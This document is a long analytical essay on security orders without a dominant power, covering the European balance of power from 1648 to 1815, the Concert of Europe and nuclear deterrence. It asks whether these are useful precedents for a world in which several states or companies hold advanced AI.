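# Security orders without a hegemon, and whether they are precedents for a world of many AI powers

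## What a security order without a hegemon is, and what a precedent can show

A security order is the set of arrangements, written or unwritten, through which states that could ruin one another mostly avoid doing so. In some orders, a hegemon is strong enough to set and enforce the rules for all the other states, as Rome was around the Mediterranean under the emperors. In others, several great powers coexist with nobody above them to punish a cheat or stop an aggressor. Orders without a hegemon have drawn new interest because several states or companies may come to hold advanced artificial intelligence at once, which raises the question of whether they can live together safely when none can enforce rules on the rest.

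History offers three main cases to reason from:

- The European balance of power, 1648 to 1815. From the end of the Thirty Years' War to the defeat of Napoleon, states armed and formed alliances against whichever of them threatened to dominate.
- The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1854. The powers that had beaten Napoleon, and soon France as well, settled many disputes by consulting one another, until Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea.
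- Mutual nuclear deterrence, which took shape between 1945 and 1972 and still operates. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, held back from attacking each other because each could expect a devastating reply.

The years from 1854 to 1945, with their two world wars, supply the main example of breakdown.

### Anarchy and the problems it creates

Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy for the absence of any authority above states. When a state breaks a treaty, the states it harms have no higher authority to enforce it. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them, so the word does not imply chaos.

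Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how cooperation can fail even among states that all want peace. He started from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like to share the stag, but each will stay only if he trusts the rest to stay, so a hunter who voices a doubt gives the others a reason to leave. For states, sharing the stag corresponds to mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. Unlike the hunters, states also have to worry that a rival that is content today may have a different government in ten years.

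The traditional answer is balancing, which means arming or allying to stop the strongest power from dominating, as Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did against Napoleon in 1813. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, quote a definition of the result as an equilibrium that keeps any state from becoming "sufficiently strong to enforce its will upon the rest." They also complain that the phrase "balance of power" mixes description with approval. The complaint is fair, because a writer who reports that a balance exists is often also recommending it.

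Balancing can create a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but he thought Grey had overlooked how long German trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British fleet.

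Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states can fight even when they understand each other's motives perfectly, because of a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. An example with invented numbers illustrates his model. States A and B dispute something worth 1 unit a year to whoever holds all of it. Each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10 units. A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and a 70 percent chance from next year on. B would lose 2 units by fighting, whoever won.

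If B fights now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus a war cost of 2, or 4 in total. If B waits, the most A can offer it this year is the whole year's benefit, worth 1. After that, the stronger A will demand nine tenths of the prize, the most B would concede without fighting, and B's remaining tenth is worth 0.9 over all later years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, but A cannot commit now to honoring it once A is stronger. Fearon's general condition for the attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one.

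Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Proof of good intentions can ease a security dilemma, in which a state misreads its rival's military buildup, but it does much less when the state already believes its rival's assurances and fears the future balance of forces.

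A state that cannot rely on promises can still try deterrence, which means persuading a rival that an attack would not be worth it. Deterrence by denial reduces what the attacker can hope to gain. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, calls this making the target "indigestible." Switzerland tried to do this in the Second World War by fortifying the Alps. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm in return, as when a nuclear power threatens to destroy an invader's cities. Between nuclear rivals, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

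### Three meanings of stability

People who praise or condemn these orders usually call them stable or unstable, but those words can refer to at least three different things. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) examines how the number of independent powers affects stability. It defines stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics: no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur.

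A security order can prevent hegemony without preventing war or protecting weaker states. In eighteenth-century Europe no state subdued all the others, but the great powers fought one another repeatedly, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole of Poland. Between 1914 and 1945 coalitions twice stopped Germany from dominating Europe, but it took two world wars. The Cold War looks almost like the opposite case, because its two leading powers never fought a major war against each other, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and left the United States without an equal.

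A claim that the balance of power kept Europe stable for centuries may be true if "stable" means that no state dominated the rest, but false if it means that the states stayed at peace. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because an order that blocks would-be hegemons by fighting them every generation is little reassurance if the next such war involves weapons that AI has helped to design.

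### A world of several AI powers

A distributed AI world is one in which several states or companies hold comparable advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. Each would have its own models and computing centers, and each could refuse to let the others inspect them. If one began training a system that the others thought reckless, they could protest, bargain, threaten or sabotage, but they could not order it to stop. Companies add a complication because they answer to governments that may be rivals.

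Many people think a world of many AI powers would end badly, and that a single project, state or world authority must secure a good outcome. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, traces the national and international forms of this idea to the early nuclear age. The national form draws on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The international form draws on the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under that plan, nations would have handed nuclear technology to an international body with control over the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

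A hegemon or a world authority is attractive because it could enforce the bargains that Fearon's states cannot keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument and finds a significant risk of preemptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Racing is dangerous even without a war. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

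The nuclear record also raises problems for the single-authority view. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it saw as a way to lock in American dominance, and a rival that is behind in AI might well see a similar plan the same way. A single national project has to keep its lead, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, doubts that it could. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord expects that even with equally strong security, the key ideas in AI would leak and other teams would stay close behind. If he is right, the world may end up with several AI powers whether or not anyone prefers it. Some writers have therefore begun to ask how such powers might deter one another. The best-known result is the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

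### How an argument from precedent works

Arguing from precedent requires identifying the conditions that sustained the old order and then checking whether the new case has them. Nuclear rivals have avoided war for decades, but that alone doesn't show that AI rivals can too.

Given anarchy, Jervis asked, why "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that states are much harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to strike at the first ambiguous sign of danger. After 1815, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and could not wait, so it wanted a tight system that regulated most disputes, and it claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of other states.

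Powers therefore cooperate more easily when they have a margin of time, so that each could be deceived for a while and still recover. For AI, we can investigate whether a power that discovers a rival has secretly pulled ahead could still catch up or defend itself. If an AI lead of a few months proved decisive, every power would be in Austria's position, and Britain's relaxed diplomacy would not be a useful precedent.

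Even a careful argument of this kind rests on thin evidence. Hatz reports that scholars of the nuclear case point to its sample size of one and its lack of a counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how often it ends in peace. If the risk of a major nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would still have been about 64 percent. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that an order is safe, since a fairly dangerous order would probably produce one too.

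Selection makes this worse, since writers pick the European balance as a precedent because it lasted. In ancient China, several large kingdoms also fought and allied against one another for about two centuries, until Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC. Anyone who draws lessons only from Europe will overrate how reliably balancing works. That is a good reason to test the theory across world history, as *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) set out to do.

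Specialists still disagree about the causes. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential theorist of the balance of power in the later twentieth century, held that a world of two great powers is safer than a world of many, whereas Deutsch and Singer argued that more powers make for more stability. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020) attributes such opposite conclusions partly to the theorists' starting assumptions and simplified models. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* questions the belief that a world of many powers is more dangerous, and describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity." Jervis's later essay, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, examines whether his own concept fits the Cold War, the rivalry to which people most often apply it. If the superpowers mainly frightened each other by accident, the lesson for AI rivals is to reassure each other, but if their aims really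 clashed, reassurance would have achieved less and deterrence has the better claim to the credit.

### Where the nuclear analogy has misled

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common enough that scholars also study where they fail. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One recurrent mistake is to call AI competition as a whole an "arms race." Most of the scholars in the review reject that label because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and only some of the competition concerns weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that great-power leaders who use the label intensify the competition and risk a spiral into less safe practices.

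Nuclear institutions are hard to adapt to AI because the technologies differ physically. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many authors have proposed as a model for AI, tracks tangible nuclear material, whereas software changes quickly and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Some researchers would therefore track advanced chips, much as inspectors track uranium. But chips give off no radiation, and controlling them becomes much less useful once somebody publishes a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Hatz finds no close nuclear parallel to the problem of published weights.

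The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima alarmed the world about nuclear weapons, and no event has yet done the same for AI. Diplomats also had time to work against the spread of nuclear weapons. By McNamara's count, they took roughly 25 years to negotiate a workable framework and bring it into force.

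Writers also choose precedents partly for convenience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on the nuclear case: the scale of the danger, the long record of agreements between hostile superpowers, and the intuitions about deterrence that people in AI already share. The first two are relevant to whether the cases are alike, but the third only makes the comparison easier to explain and would hold even if the comparison were wrong.

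Hatz nonetheless defends the analogy because it gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, helps them avoid plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. This is a reasonable defense of the literature, but it does not justify using the analogy to make predictions. Someone who expects a balance among AI powers to hold because the nuclear one has held is relying on the conditions behind the nuclear peace being present again.

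## 1648 to 1815: the European balance of power

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. France was the strongest state in Europe for most of the next seventy years. Its king, Louis XIV, kept the continent's largest army and used it to push his borders north and east.

Other states were slow to combine against Louis XIV. When he invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, the English king was taking his money, and England fought on his side for two years. That changed in 1689, after William of Orange, the Dutch leader and Louis's most stubborn enemy, became king of England. England, the Dutch, Austria, Spain and several German princes then fought France together until 1697, when the war ended with neither side winning.

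In 1700 the childless king of Spain died and left his whole empire to Louis XIV's grandson Philip. England, the Dutch and Austria went to war to keep France and Spain from acting as one power. They wanted to give the Spanish throne to an Austrian archduke, Charles, but in 1711 Charles unexpectedly inherited Austria. The British did not want Spain joined to Austria any more than to France, so they made peace. Under the Utrecht settlement of 1713, Philip kept Spain and its colonies and gave up his claim to the French throne, while Austria took most of Spain's lands in Italy and the Netherlands. The negotiators included the balance of power among the stated purposes of the treaty between Britain and Spain.

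The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), thought Britain's wars with France just, and perhaps even necessary, but "too far pushed." He argued that Britain could have had the peace of 1697 in 1692, the terms of Utrecht several years before 1713, and the peace of 1748 in 1743. He blamed British "imprudent vehemence" for more than half of the wars with France and all of the public debt. He also wrote that Britain's allies counted on its strength as if it were their own, so they turned down reasonable terms and fought on at British expense. His example was Maria Theresa of Austria, who refused a settlement with Prussia because she expected Parliament to back her. A coalition needs at least one member that is certain to fight, but that certainty can make the war harder to end.

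### Which states the balance protected

In *The True Concept of a Balance of Power*, the Prussian diplomat Friedrich von Gentz (1806) wrote that a balance exists among neighboring states when any of them that attacked another's independence or basic rights would meet "effective resistance from some quarter" and put itself in danger. He rejected the idea, suggested by the phrase "balance of power", that the states must be equal, like weights on a pair of scales. On his view, a small state can be safe beside a large one if another state will fight for it.

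Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *The balance of power*, used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when a state is safe from the others. In the simplest version, each state holds a share of total power, and any coalition with more than half can defeat the rest. A state is safe if at least one such coalition would lose its majority without it.

| Shares of total power | Majority coalitions that need every member | State that no coalition needs |
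|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 20, 15 | 40+25, 40+20, 40+15, 25+20+15 | None |
| 45, 30, 22, 3 | 45+30, 45+22, 30+22 | The state with 3 |

If four states hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of power, even the weakest has protection. Suppose the two strongest plan to divide its 15 units between them. If the strongest took more than 10, it would hold over half of all power and could dictate to every other state, including its partner. The weakest state can point this out and make a better offer, either to join the two middle states against the strongest or to join the strongest against one of them.

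A state with 3 units can make no such offer when the others hold 45, 30 and 22, because its units would lift the strongest only to 48. The other three can therefore divide it up safely, since the two middle states together hold 52 and could outweigh the strongest even if it took all 3 units.

A state can survive and still lose land, so Niou and colleagues distinguish system stability, in which every state survives, from resource stability, in which every state also keeps what it has. In the same example, with shares of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the weakest state can protect itself when in danger by giving 10 units, two thirds of its power, to the strongest. The strongest then has exactly 50, enough to block any coalition against it. The other three also have 50 between them, so they can block the strongest, but only if they all hold together. The two middle states therefore need the weakest to survive,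 even though it has only 5 units left.

This assumes that power can be added up, that the larger side always wins, that every state can measure the others' power, and that the shares stay fixed. If the state with 40 grew by half while the others did not grow, its 60 would equal their combined 60, and after any further growth no coalition could stop it. States that see this coming have a motive to attack early, for the reason Fearon gave, and Niou and colleagues devote a separate chapter to preventive war.

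Poland in the later eighteenth century was in much the same position as the state with 3. It was large, but a single deputy could paralyze its parliament, and its army was tiny for a country of its size. Around 1770 Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria, and Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia, Austria and Prussia should all take Polish land, so that none would gain too much on the others. They did so in 1772, Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and the three powers divided what was left in 1795. The Poles fought back in 1792 and 1794 without military help from any great power.

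Whether the balance of power failed in Poland depends on what it was supposed to do. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Campbell and Burns quote, asked only that no state be able "absolutely to predominate and prescribe laws to the others." The partitions met that standard, since three rivals grew without fighting one another and none came to dominate. The balance clearly failed by Gentz's standard, though, because Poland's neighbors destroyed its independence at little danger to themselves. The coalition arithmetic supports Vattel's reading. A balance protects states whose strength others need, and it can even give the great powers a reason to divide up a weak neighbor, because compensating everyone at its expense is easier than war.

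### Why France took seven coalitions to defeat

From 1792 the French Revolution put the system under far greater strain. The revolutionary government raised mass armies that the professional forces of its neighbors could not match, and after 1799 Napoleon commanded the French armies. Historians usually count seven coalitions against France.

| Coalition | Main opponents of France | How it ended |
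|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew; Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | France beat Prussia at Jena and Russia at Friedland |
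| Fifth, 1809 | Britain, Austria | France beat Austria at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | The allies won at Waterloo |

Austria, Prussia and Russia did not fight France together until 1813. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805, Austria stayed out in 1806, and Austria fought without the other two in 1809. The powers that could form a successful coalition were there throughout, but Napoleon was able to defeat them one or two at a time.

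Balance-of-power theory has trouble explaining this record. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argued that Napoleon threatened the states system as much as the Soviet Union later did, but that states balanced against the Soviet Union and not against him. This puzzled them because conditions seemed to favor resistance. Napoleon's enemies had more resources than he did, the threat was obvious, and in their view the weapons of the day favored the defender.

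One explanation is buck-passing, which means leaving others to resist a threat. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain in *The Balance of Power in World History* that every state benefits if a would-be hegemon fails, including those that did nothing to stop it, so each has a reason to let others do the fighting. Distant states feel this temptation most. A state bordering the aggressor may even bandwagon, meaning it joins the winning side as a junior partner to avoid ruin.

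Rosecrance and Lo added that Napoleon exploited these temptations. Each victory made his next threat more believable, and he offered rewards, usually territory, to governments that stayed out. Austria received Venice when it made peace in 1797. Prussia, which had been neutral since 1795, accepted Hanover from Napoleon in 1806, although it belonged to the king of Britain. After Russia made peace in 1807, it conquered Finland from Sweden with French encouragement.

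Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, disputed this account. He argued that states left the coalitions because France had beaten them, and that a government that signs a treaty while an enemy army is outside its capital has not chosen to bandwagon. He listed ten departures between 1793 and 1807 and traced eight to French victories, invasion, occupation or the threat of invasion. He attributed the other two to a quarrel over Polish territory and to the hostility of Russia's Tsar Paul toward Britain. The partition of Poland was therefore still causing mistrust among the powers in 1800.

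He is persuasive about Austria, which came back to fight after each defeat, but less so about Prussia. He says the Prussians were exhausted and their army was out of date, which may well be true, but they also stayed neutral for eleven years while Austria lost three wars, and then they took Hanover. Defeat and buck-passing were connected in any case, because France could crush Austria more easily in 1805 with Prussia standing aside.

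Whiteneck's own explanation centers on Britain, and he models it as a small game. A continental state decides whether to join a coalition, and France decides whether to threaten or reward that state. Each side ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). France does better by threatening, whatever the other state does. If Britain is not seriously engaged, a threatened state ranks staying out at 2 and joining at 1, so it stays out. If Britain sends money, ships and troops, joining rises to 4 and staying out falls to 1, so the state joins. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit the history, so the game clarifies his claim but doesn't prove it. The war of 1805 also counts somewhat against him, since Austria had British subsidies and still lost within months. British armies had no lasting foothold on the continent until they landed in Portugal in 1808. The coalitions that won, in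 1813 and 1815, had both British money and a large British army.

Britain could play this part because of its location. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) added geography to the coalition model by letting states differ in how well they can attack and defend. They concluded that only particular countries can act as "balancers," and gave Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as their example. A state protected by the sea can lose an ally, wait a few years and pay for another attempt. Austria, by contrast, had French troops forty miles from Vienna in 1800 and had to accept the terms it was offered.

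Napoleon's dominance of Europe ended after he invaded Russia in 1812 and lost most of his army there. Prussia changed sides early the next year, and Austria followed in August. In March 1814 the four main allies promised one another at Chaumont not to make a separate peace, and they kept that promise when Napoleon returned from exile in 1815. By then they were already negotiating the Vienna settlement, which was meant to make another such war unnecessary.

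It is hard to know how much balancing contributed to France's defeat. Coalitions did eventually win, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but only after Napoleon made the mistake of invading Russia in 1812, which the theory could not have predicted. From 1807 until the invasion, he controlled or had intimidated nearly every state on the continent west of Russia.

### Tests at sea and outside Europe

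A longer run of cases helps distinguish a tendency from luck. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares coalitions against the leading power on the European continent with coalitions against the leading sea power in the global maritime system, over five centuries beginning in 1495. States often combined against a power that threatened to dominate Europe. They combined much less often against the leading sea power, and coalitions against it were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated. States were also more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

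Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers mostly want access to markets and are less interested in taking land from other great powers. This corrects the coalition arithmetic, which treats all shares of power as equivalent. After Trafalgar in 1805, Britain was more dominant at sea than France ever was on land, yet the other powers took British subsidies and fought France. They were responding to what each country could do to them, and Britain's navy could not attack an inland capital such as Vienna.

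Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the theory holds outside modern Europe. They pointed out that scholars had built it to explain European history, so more European evidence could not show that it applied elsewhere. They therefore assembled eight studies of premodern or non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbors from 900 to 600 BC, ancient India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The studies examined whether one state came to dominate most of the system, and whether other states had armed, allied or copied the leader's methods to stop it. The second test gave the theory a better chance, since states might have balanced as predicted and still lost.

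They report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance." They explain this partly by buck-passing and uncertainty. Several states may look dangerous at once, and a coalition that brings down one of them can clear the way for another. An ambitious state can also make separate offers to its opponents, as Napoleon did, and this works best when one power is already well ahead and the others most need to cooperate.

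Hume had described the classic example more than two centuries earlier. He wrote that Rome subdued its neighbors one after another and never met a general alliance against it. During Hannibal's invasion of Italy, when the winner stood to dominate the Mediterranean, Philip of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning and then joined him. Rhodes and the Achaean League later helped Rome defeat Macedon. Hume credited only one ruler with understanding the situation, Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage because he did not want Rome left without a rival. Hume added that in his own day everyone accepted the principle of balancing power in theory, but that it influenced governments little more than it had in antiquity.

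Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the group's conclusions in a 2009 reply. Defenders of the theory can also make a narrower claim. Levy and Thompson, for example, never thought the theory universal, and they apply it only to Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of this literature, thinks a "weak" version of the theory might survive but would rather study balancing as one behavior among several. The Assyrian and Roman cases do seem to refute any claim that balances form automatically, but it remains possible that balancing works under certain conditions and that Europe happened to have them.

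A balance of power probably depends in part on fresh powers joining from the edge of the system, because without them a would-be hegemon has to beat only the neighbors it can already reach. Kaufman and colleagues take this idea from the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that Europe escaped domination because states on its margins, Russia above all and later the United States, repeatedly intervened against the strongest power at the center. Napoleon's defeat fits this argument well. In 1812 the two great powers still outside his control were Britain, which he could not reach, and Russia, which was too big for him to hold.

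Acharya (2025) reads the non-European record more hopefully in *Pharaohs, Maharajas, and the Making of a Multipolar World*, published in Foreign Policy. His main case is the Middle East of the fourteenth century BC, when Egypt, the Hittites, Mitanni, Assyria and Babylon dealt with one another as equals. Some 350 letters found at Amarna in Egypt show their kings calling each other brother, exchanging envoys and gifts, and complaining bitterly when a gift was too small. In 1259 BC Egypt and the Hittites signed a treaty promising not to attack each other and to help each other if a third party attacked. Acharya credits this system with about 200 years of stability, twice as long as the Concert of Europe.

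That figure depends on what counts as stability. No hegemon emerged, but the Hittites broke the power of Mitanni before the end of the fourteenth century, and Egypt and the Hittites fought a major battle at Kadesh about fifteen years before their treaty. The kings also campaigned freely against smaller neighbors. The letters are evidence that rivals can keep up regular contact without a common superior, but they are weaker evidence that such contact keeps them all alive.

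Acharya's other case is the Indian Ocean, where merchants of all nations traded for centuries under rules that no great power enforced. In the fifteenth century the port of Malacca charged a known customs duty of 4 to 6 percent, and a written maritime code covered debts, collisions and the authority of captains. This is good evidence that trade does not need a hegemon, but weaker evidence about security, because the order had no means of stopping armed outsiders who wanted a monopoly. The Portuguese seized Malacca in 1511, and the Dutch later forced local rulers to trade only through them.

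### What kind of stability Europe got

In Europe, the balance of power prevented lasting hegemony and preserved the major states. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were all great powers in 1750 and still were in 1815, including France, which had just been defeated. Weaker states did much worse. Poland disappeared, and so did Venice, which had been independent for about a thousand years before France and Austria eliminated it in 1797.

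The balance of power was never meant to prevent war. Britain and France alone were at war with each other for more than 50 of the 127 years between 1688 and 1815, and the fighting that began in 1792 killed millions of people. The system relied on war, since a coalition that never fought could not have stopped Louis XIV or Napoleon. But some of the harm was avoidable. Hume complained that Britain kept fighting after it could have made peace on good terms, and the continental powers lost years by fighting Napoleon separately.

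Hume still thought the aim worth fighting for. He believed that "enormous monarchies" were probably destructive to human nature while they grew, while they lasted and when they fell, and he expected them to fall soon after they were established. He had Rome in mind, where emperors came to depend on hired foreign troops who had no loyalty to them and would join any rebel who offered pay and plunder.

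## 1815 to 1854: the Concert of Europe

The powers that had beaten Napoleon nearly went to war with one another over the peace settlement. At the Congress of Vienna, which began in the autumn of 1814, Tsar Alexander I of Russia demanded most of Poland, and his ally Prussia demanded all of Saxony. Austria and Britain objected, and on 3 January 1815 they signed a secret defensive alliance with France, the country they had just defeated. Alexander, who by then had got what he wanted in Poland, stopped backing Prussia, and Prussia had to settle for about half of Saxony.

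Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005) traces much of the rest of the new map to Russia's gain in Poland. Prussia took land on the Rhine as compensation, which put its army next to France. Austria took Lombardy and Venetia in northern Italy. The powers joined Belgium to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France and declared Switzerland neutral. They recognized only 38 of the more than 350 German states that had existed before Napoleon, and grouped these 38 in a German Confederation that Austria and Prussia led. Britain kept the overseas naval bases it had captured and kept maritime law off the agenda.

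The victors treated France leniently even after Napoleon's return in 1815. It kept roughly its 1790 borders, although it had to pay 700 million francs and support an army of occupation until 1818. The Duke of Wellington, who had commanded the British at Waterloo, argued that if France lost too much land, it would keep the peace only until it saw a chance to win the land back.

### The promise to meet, and the working rules

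In November 1815 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed the Quadruple Alliance. They renewed their promise to act together against France and agreed to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. They admitted France to these meetings in 1818. Lindley's *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* calls the resulting Concert of Europe the first forum in which several powers met in peacetime to manage crises. Lascurettes's *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (2017) lists 26 meetings in the century after 1814. Rulers or foreign ministers attended fewer than ten, and ambassadors handled the rest.

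The Concert had no charter and no staff. Historians have worked out its main rules from the treaties and from what the powers did:

- Consult before acting. Nobody was to change the territorial settlement without the agreement of the other great powers, or at least a discussion with them.
- Take no land alone. Powers that intervened somewhere promised beforehand not to seek territory or special privileges. Britain, France and Russia made this promise over Greece in 1827, and all five powers made it over Belgium.
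- Do not humiliate a great power. Nobody invited a lesser state to a conference, for example, if it was an enemy of one of the five.

Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, adds that no power had a veto. A government that disliked a decision could stand aside and let the others go ahead. The powers also left one another fairly free to act in certain regions, as they did with Austria in Italy and Britain in Portugal.

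### How the powers settled Belgium, 1830 to 1839

In August 1830, a month after a revolution in Paris, the Belgians rose against their Dutch king, William I. By October they had declared independence, breaking up the barrier the powers had built against France.

At least three armies might have intervened in Belgium. France could have helped the Belgians and kept some of their land, and Prussia had an interest in helping the Dutch. Nicholas I, who had succeeded Alexander in 1825, mobilized Russian troops to put down what he saw as a revolt against a lawful king. Those troops could reach Belgium only through Prussia. France warned that it would resist any Prussian intervention, and Prussia believed the warning and would not fight without allies. In late November a rising began in Warsaw, and Nicholas needed his army there instead.

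Meanwhile the five powers' representatives met in London. They agreed to separate Belgium from the Netherlands, and in January 1831 they sent ultimatums to William and then to the Belgians. The Belgians offered their throne to a son of Louis-Philippe, the new French king, who turned it down. It went to Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to the British royal family.

William attacked in August 1831, and a French army drove him back without waiting for the conference. The other powers accepted this on condition that the French leave afterwards. France tried to keep a small piece of territory, but Britain objected, and the French left in September with only an agreement to demolish some border forts.

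The Dutch still held Antwerp, and William rejected the powers' terms. In October 1832 Britain and France agreed to force his troops out. Russia left the conference, Austria and Prussia protested, and Prussia had one army corps at Aachen and another in reserve on the Rhine. The French took the citadel of Antwerp while the British navy blockaded the coast. The French troops started home three days after the Dutch surrendered. William finally signed a treaty in April 1839, and all five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality.

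The London conference deserves only part of the credit. Lindley points out that the decisive talks about the French withdrawal in 1831 took place in Paris, and that Britain and France deterred Prussia in 1832 more by acting together than through diplomacy. The rule against taking land alone held, but each time a power was tempted to break it, another was ready to resist.

### Two strains: Troppau and Egypt

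In 1820 rebels in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions. Austria, Russia and Prussia met at Troppau and declared that a state whose revolution threatened others had left the European alliance, and that the powers could bring it back by force. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, did not mind Austria acting in Naples, where it had interests, but he rejected a general right to put down revolutions. Britain stood aside when Austria crushed the revolution in Naples in 1821 and when France crushed the one in Spain in 1823.

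Lascurettes thinks Britain and the eastern powers never repaired this split. After 1822 their leading statesmen almost stopped meeting in person. But they accepted their disagreement about revolutions and still agreed on keeping the peace, and they later handled the Belgian crisis together.

The crisis of 1840 was more dangerous. Mehemet Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan, had taken Syria and in 1839 beat the sultan's army. France supported him, while the other four powers wanted to protect the sultan. In July 1840 they signed an agreement to force Mehemet Ali back, and told the French ambassador two days later. The French chief minister, Adolphe Thiers, mobilized close to half a million men and hoped that the threat to Italy and the Rhine would win concessions, but it didn't. Louis-Philippe refused to go to war and got rid of Thiers in October. Mehemet Ali gave up Syria but kept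 Egypt for his heirs, and France rejoined the Concert in 1841.

The four powers had bent two of their own rules by acting without France and embarrassing it in public, but the peace held. The historian Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, interprets the crisis as a quarrel over who should lead the Concert, and notes that Austria and Prussia helped France retreat with its honor intact. Slantchev takes the crisis as proof that the alliance against France was still a credible threat after twenty-five years.

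### Why the peace lasted: war, norms or meetings

Jervis argued that concerts arise only after wars against a would-be hegemon. Such a war is so destructive that governments stop treating war as a normal tool. It also leaves the victors unusually close to one another and suspicious of the loser, so states can't easily switch partners as they did in the eighteenth century. Slantchev objects that the victors of 1814 were close to fighting each other within months, and that two of them allied with the loser. According to Humphreys in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, Jervis also counted 1919–20 and 1945–46 as concerts. Both ended almost at once. A great war may be needed to start a concert, but it can't explain why this one kept the great powers from fighting each other for almost forty years.

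Schroeder thinks governments had changed their minds about what war could do for them. They had learned that expansion did not bring security, so they accepted painful compromises in return for rights that the treaties guaranteed. They still competed for influence, but no longer to take territory or destroy a rival. When one of them needed restraining, the others "grouped" it, meaning they drew it into joint action and used group pressure to hold it to the treaties. They seldom threatened it with a rival alliance. This system depended on Britain and Russia, which were much stronger and safer than the other three great powers and could settle most matters when they agreed.

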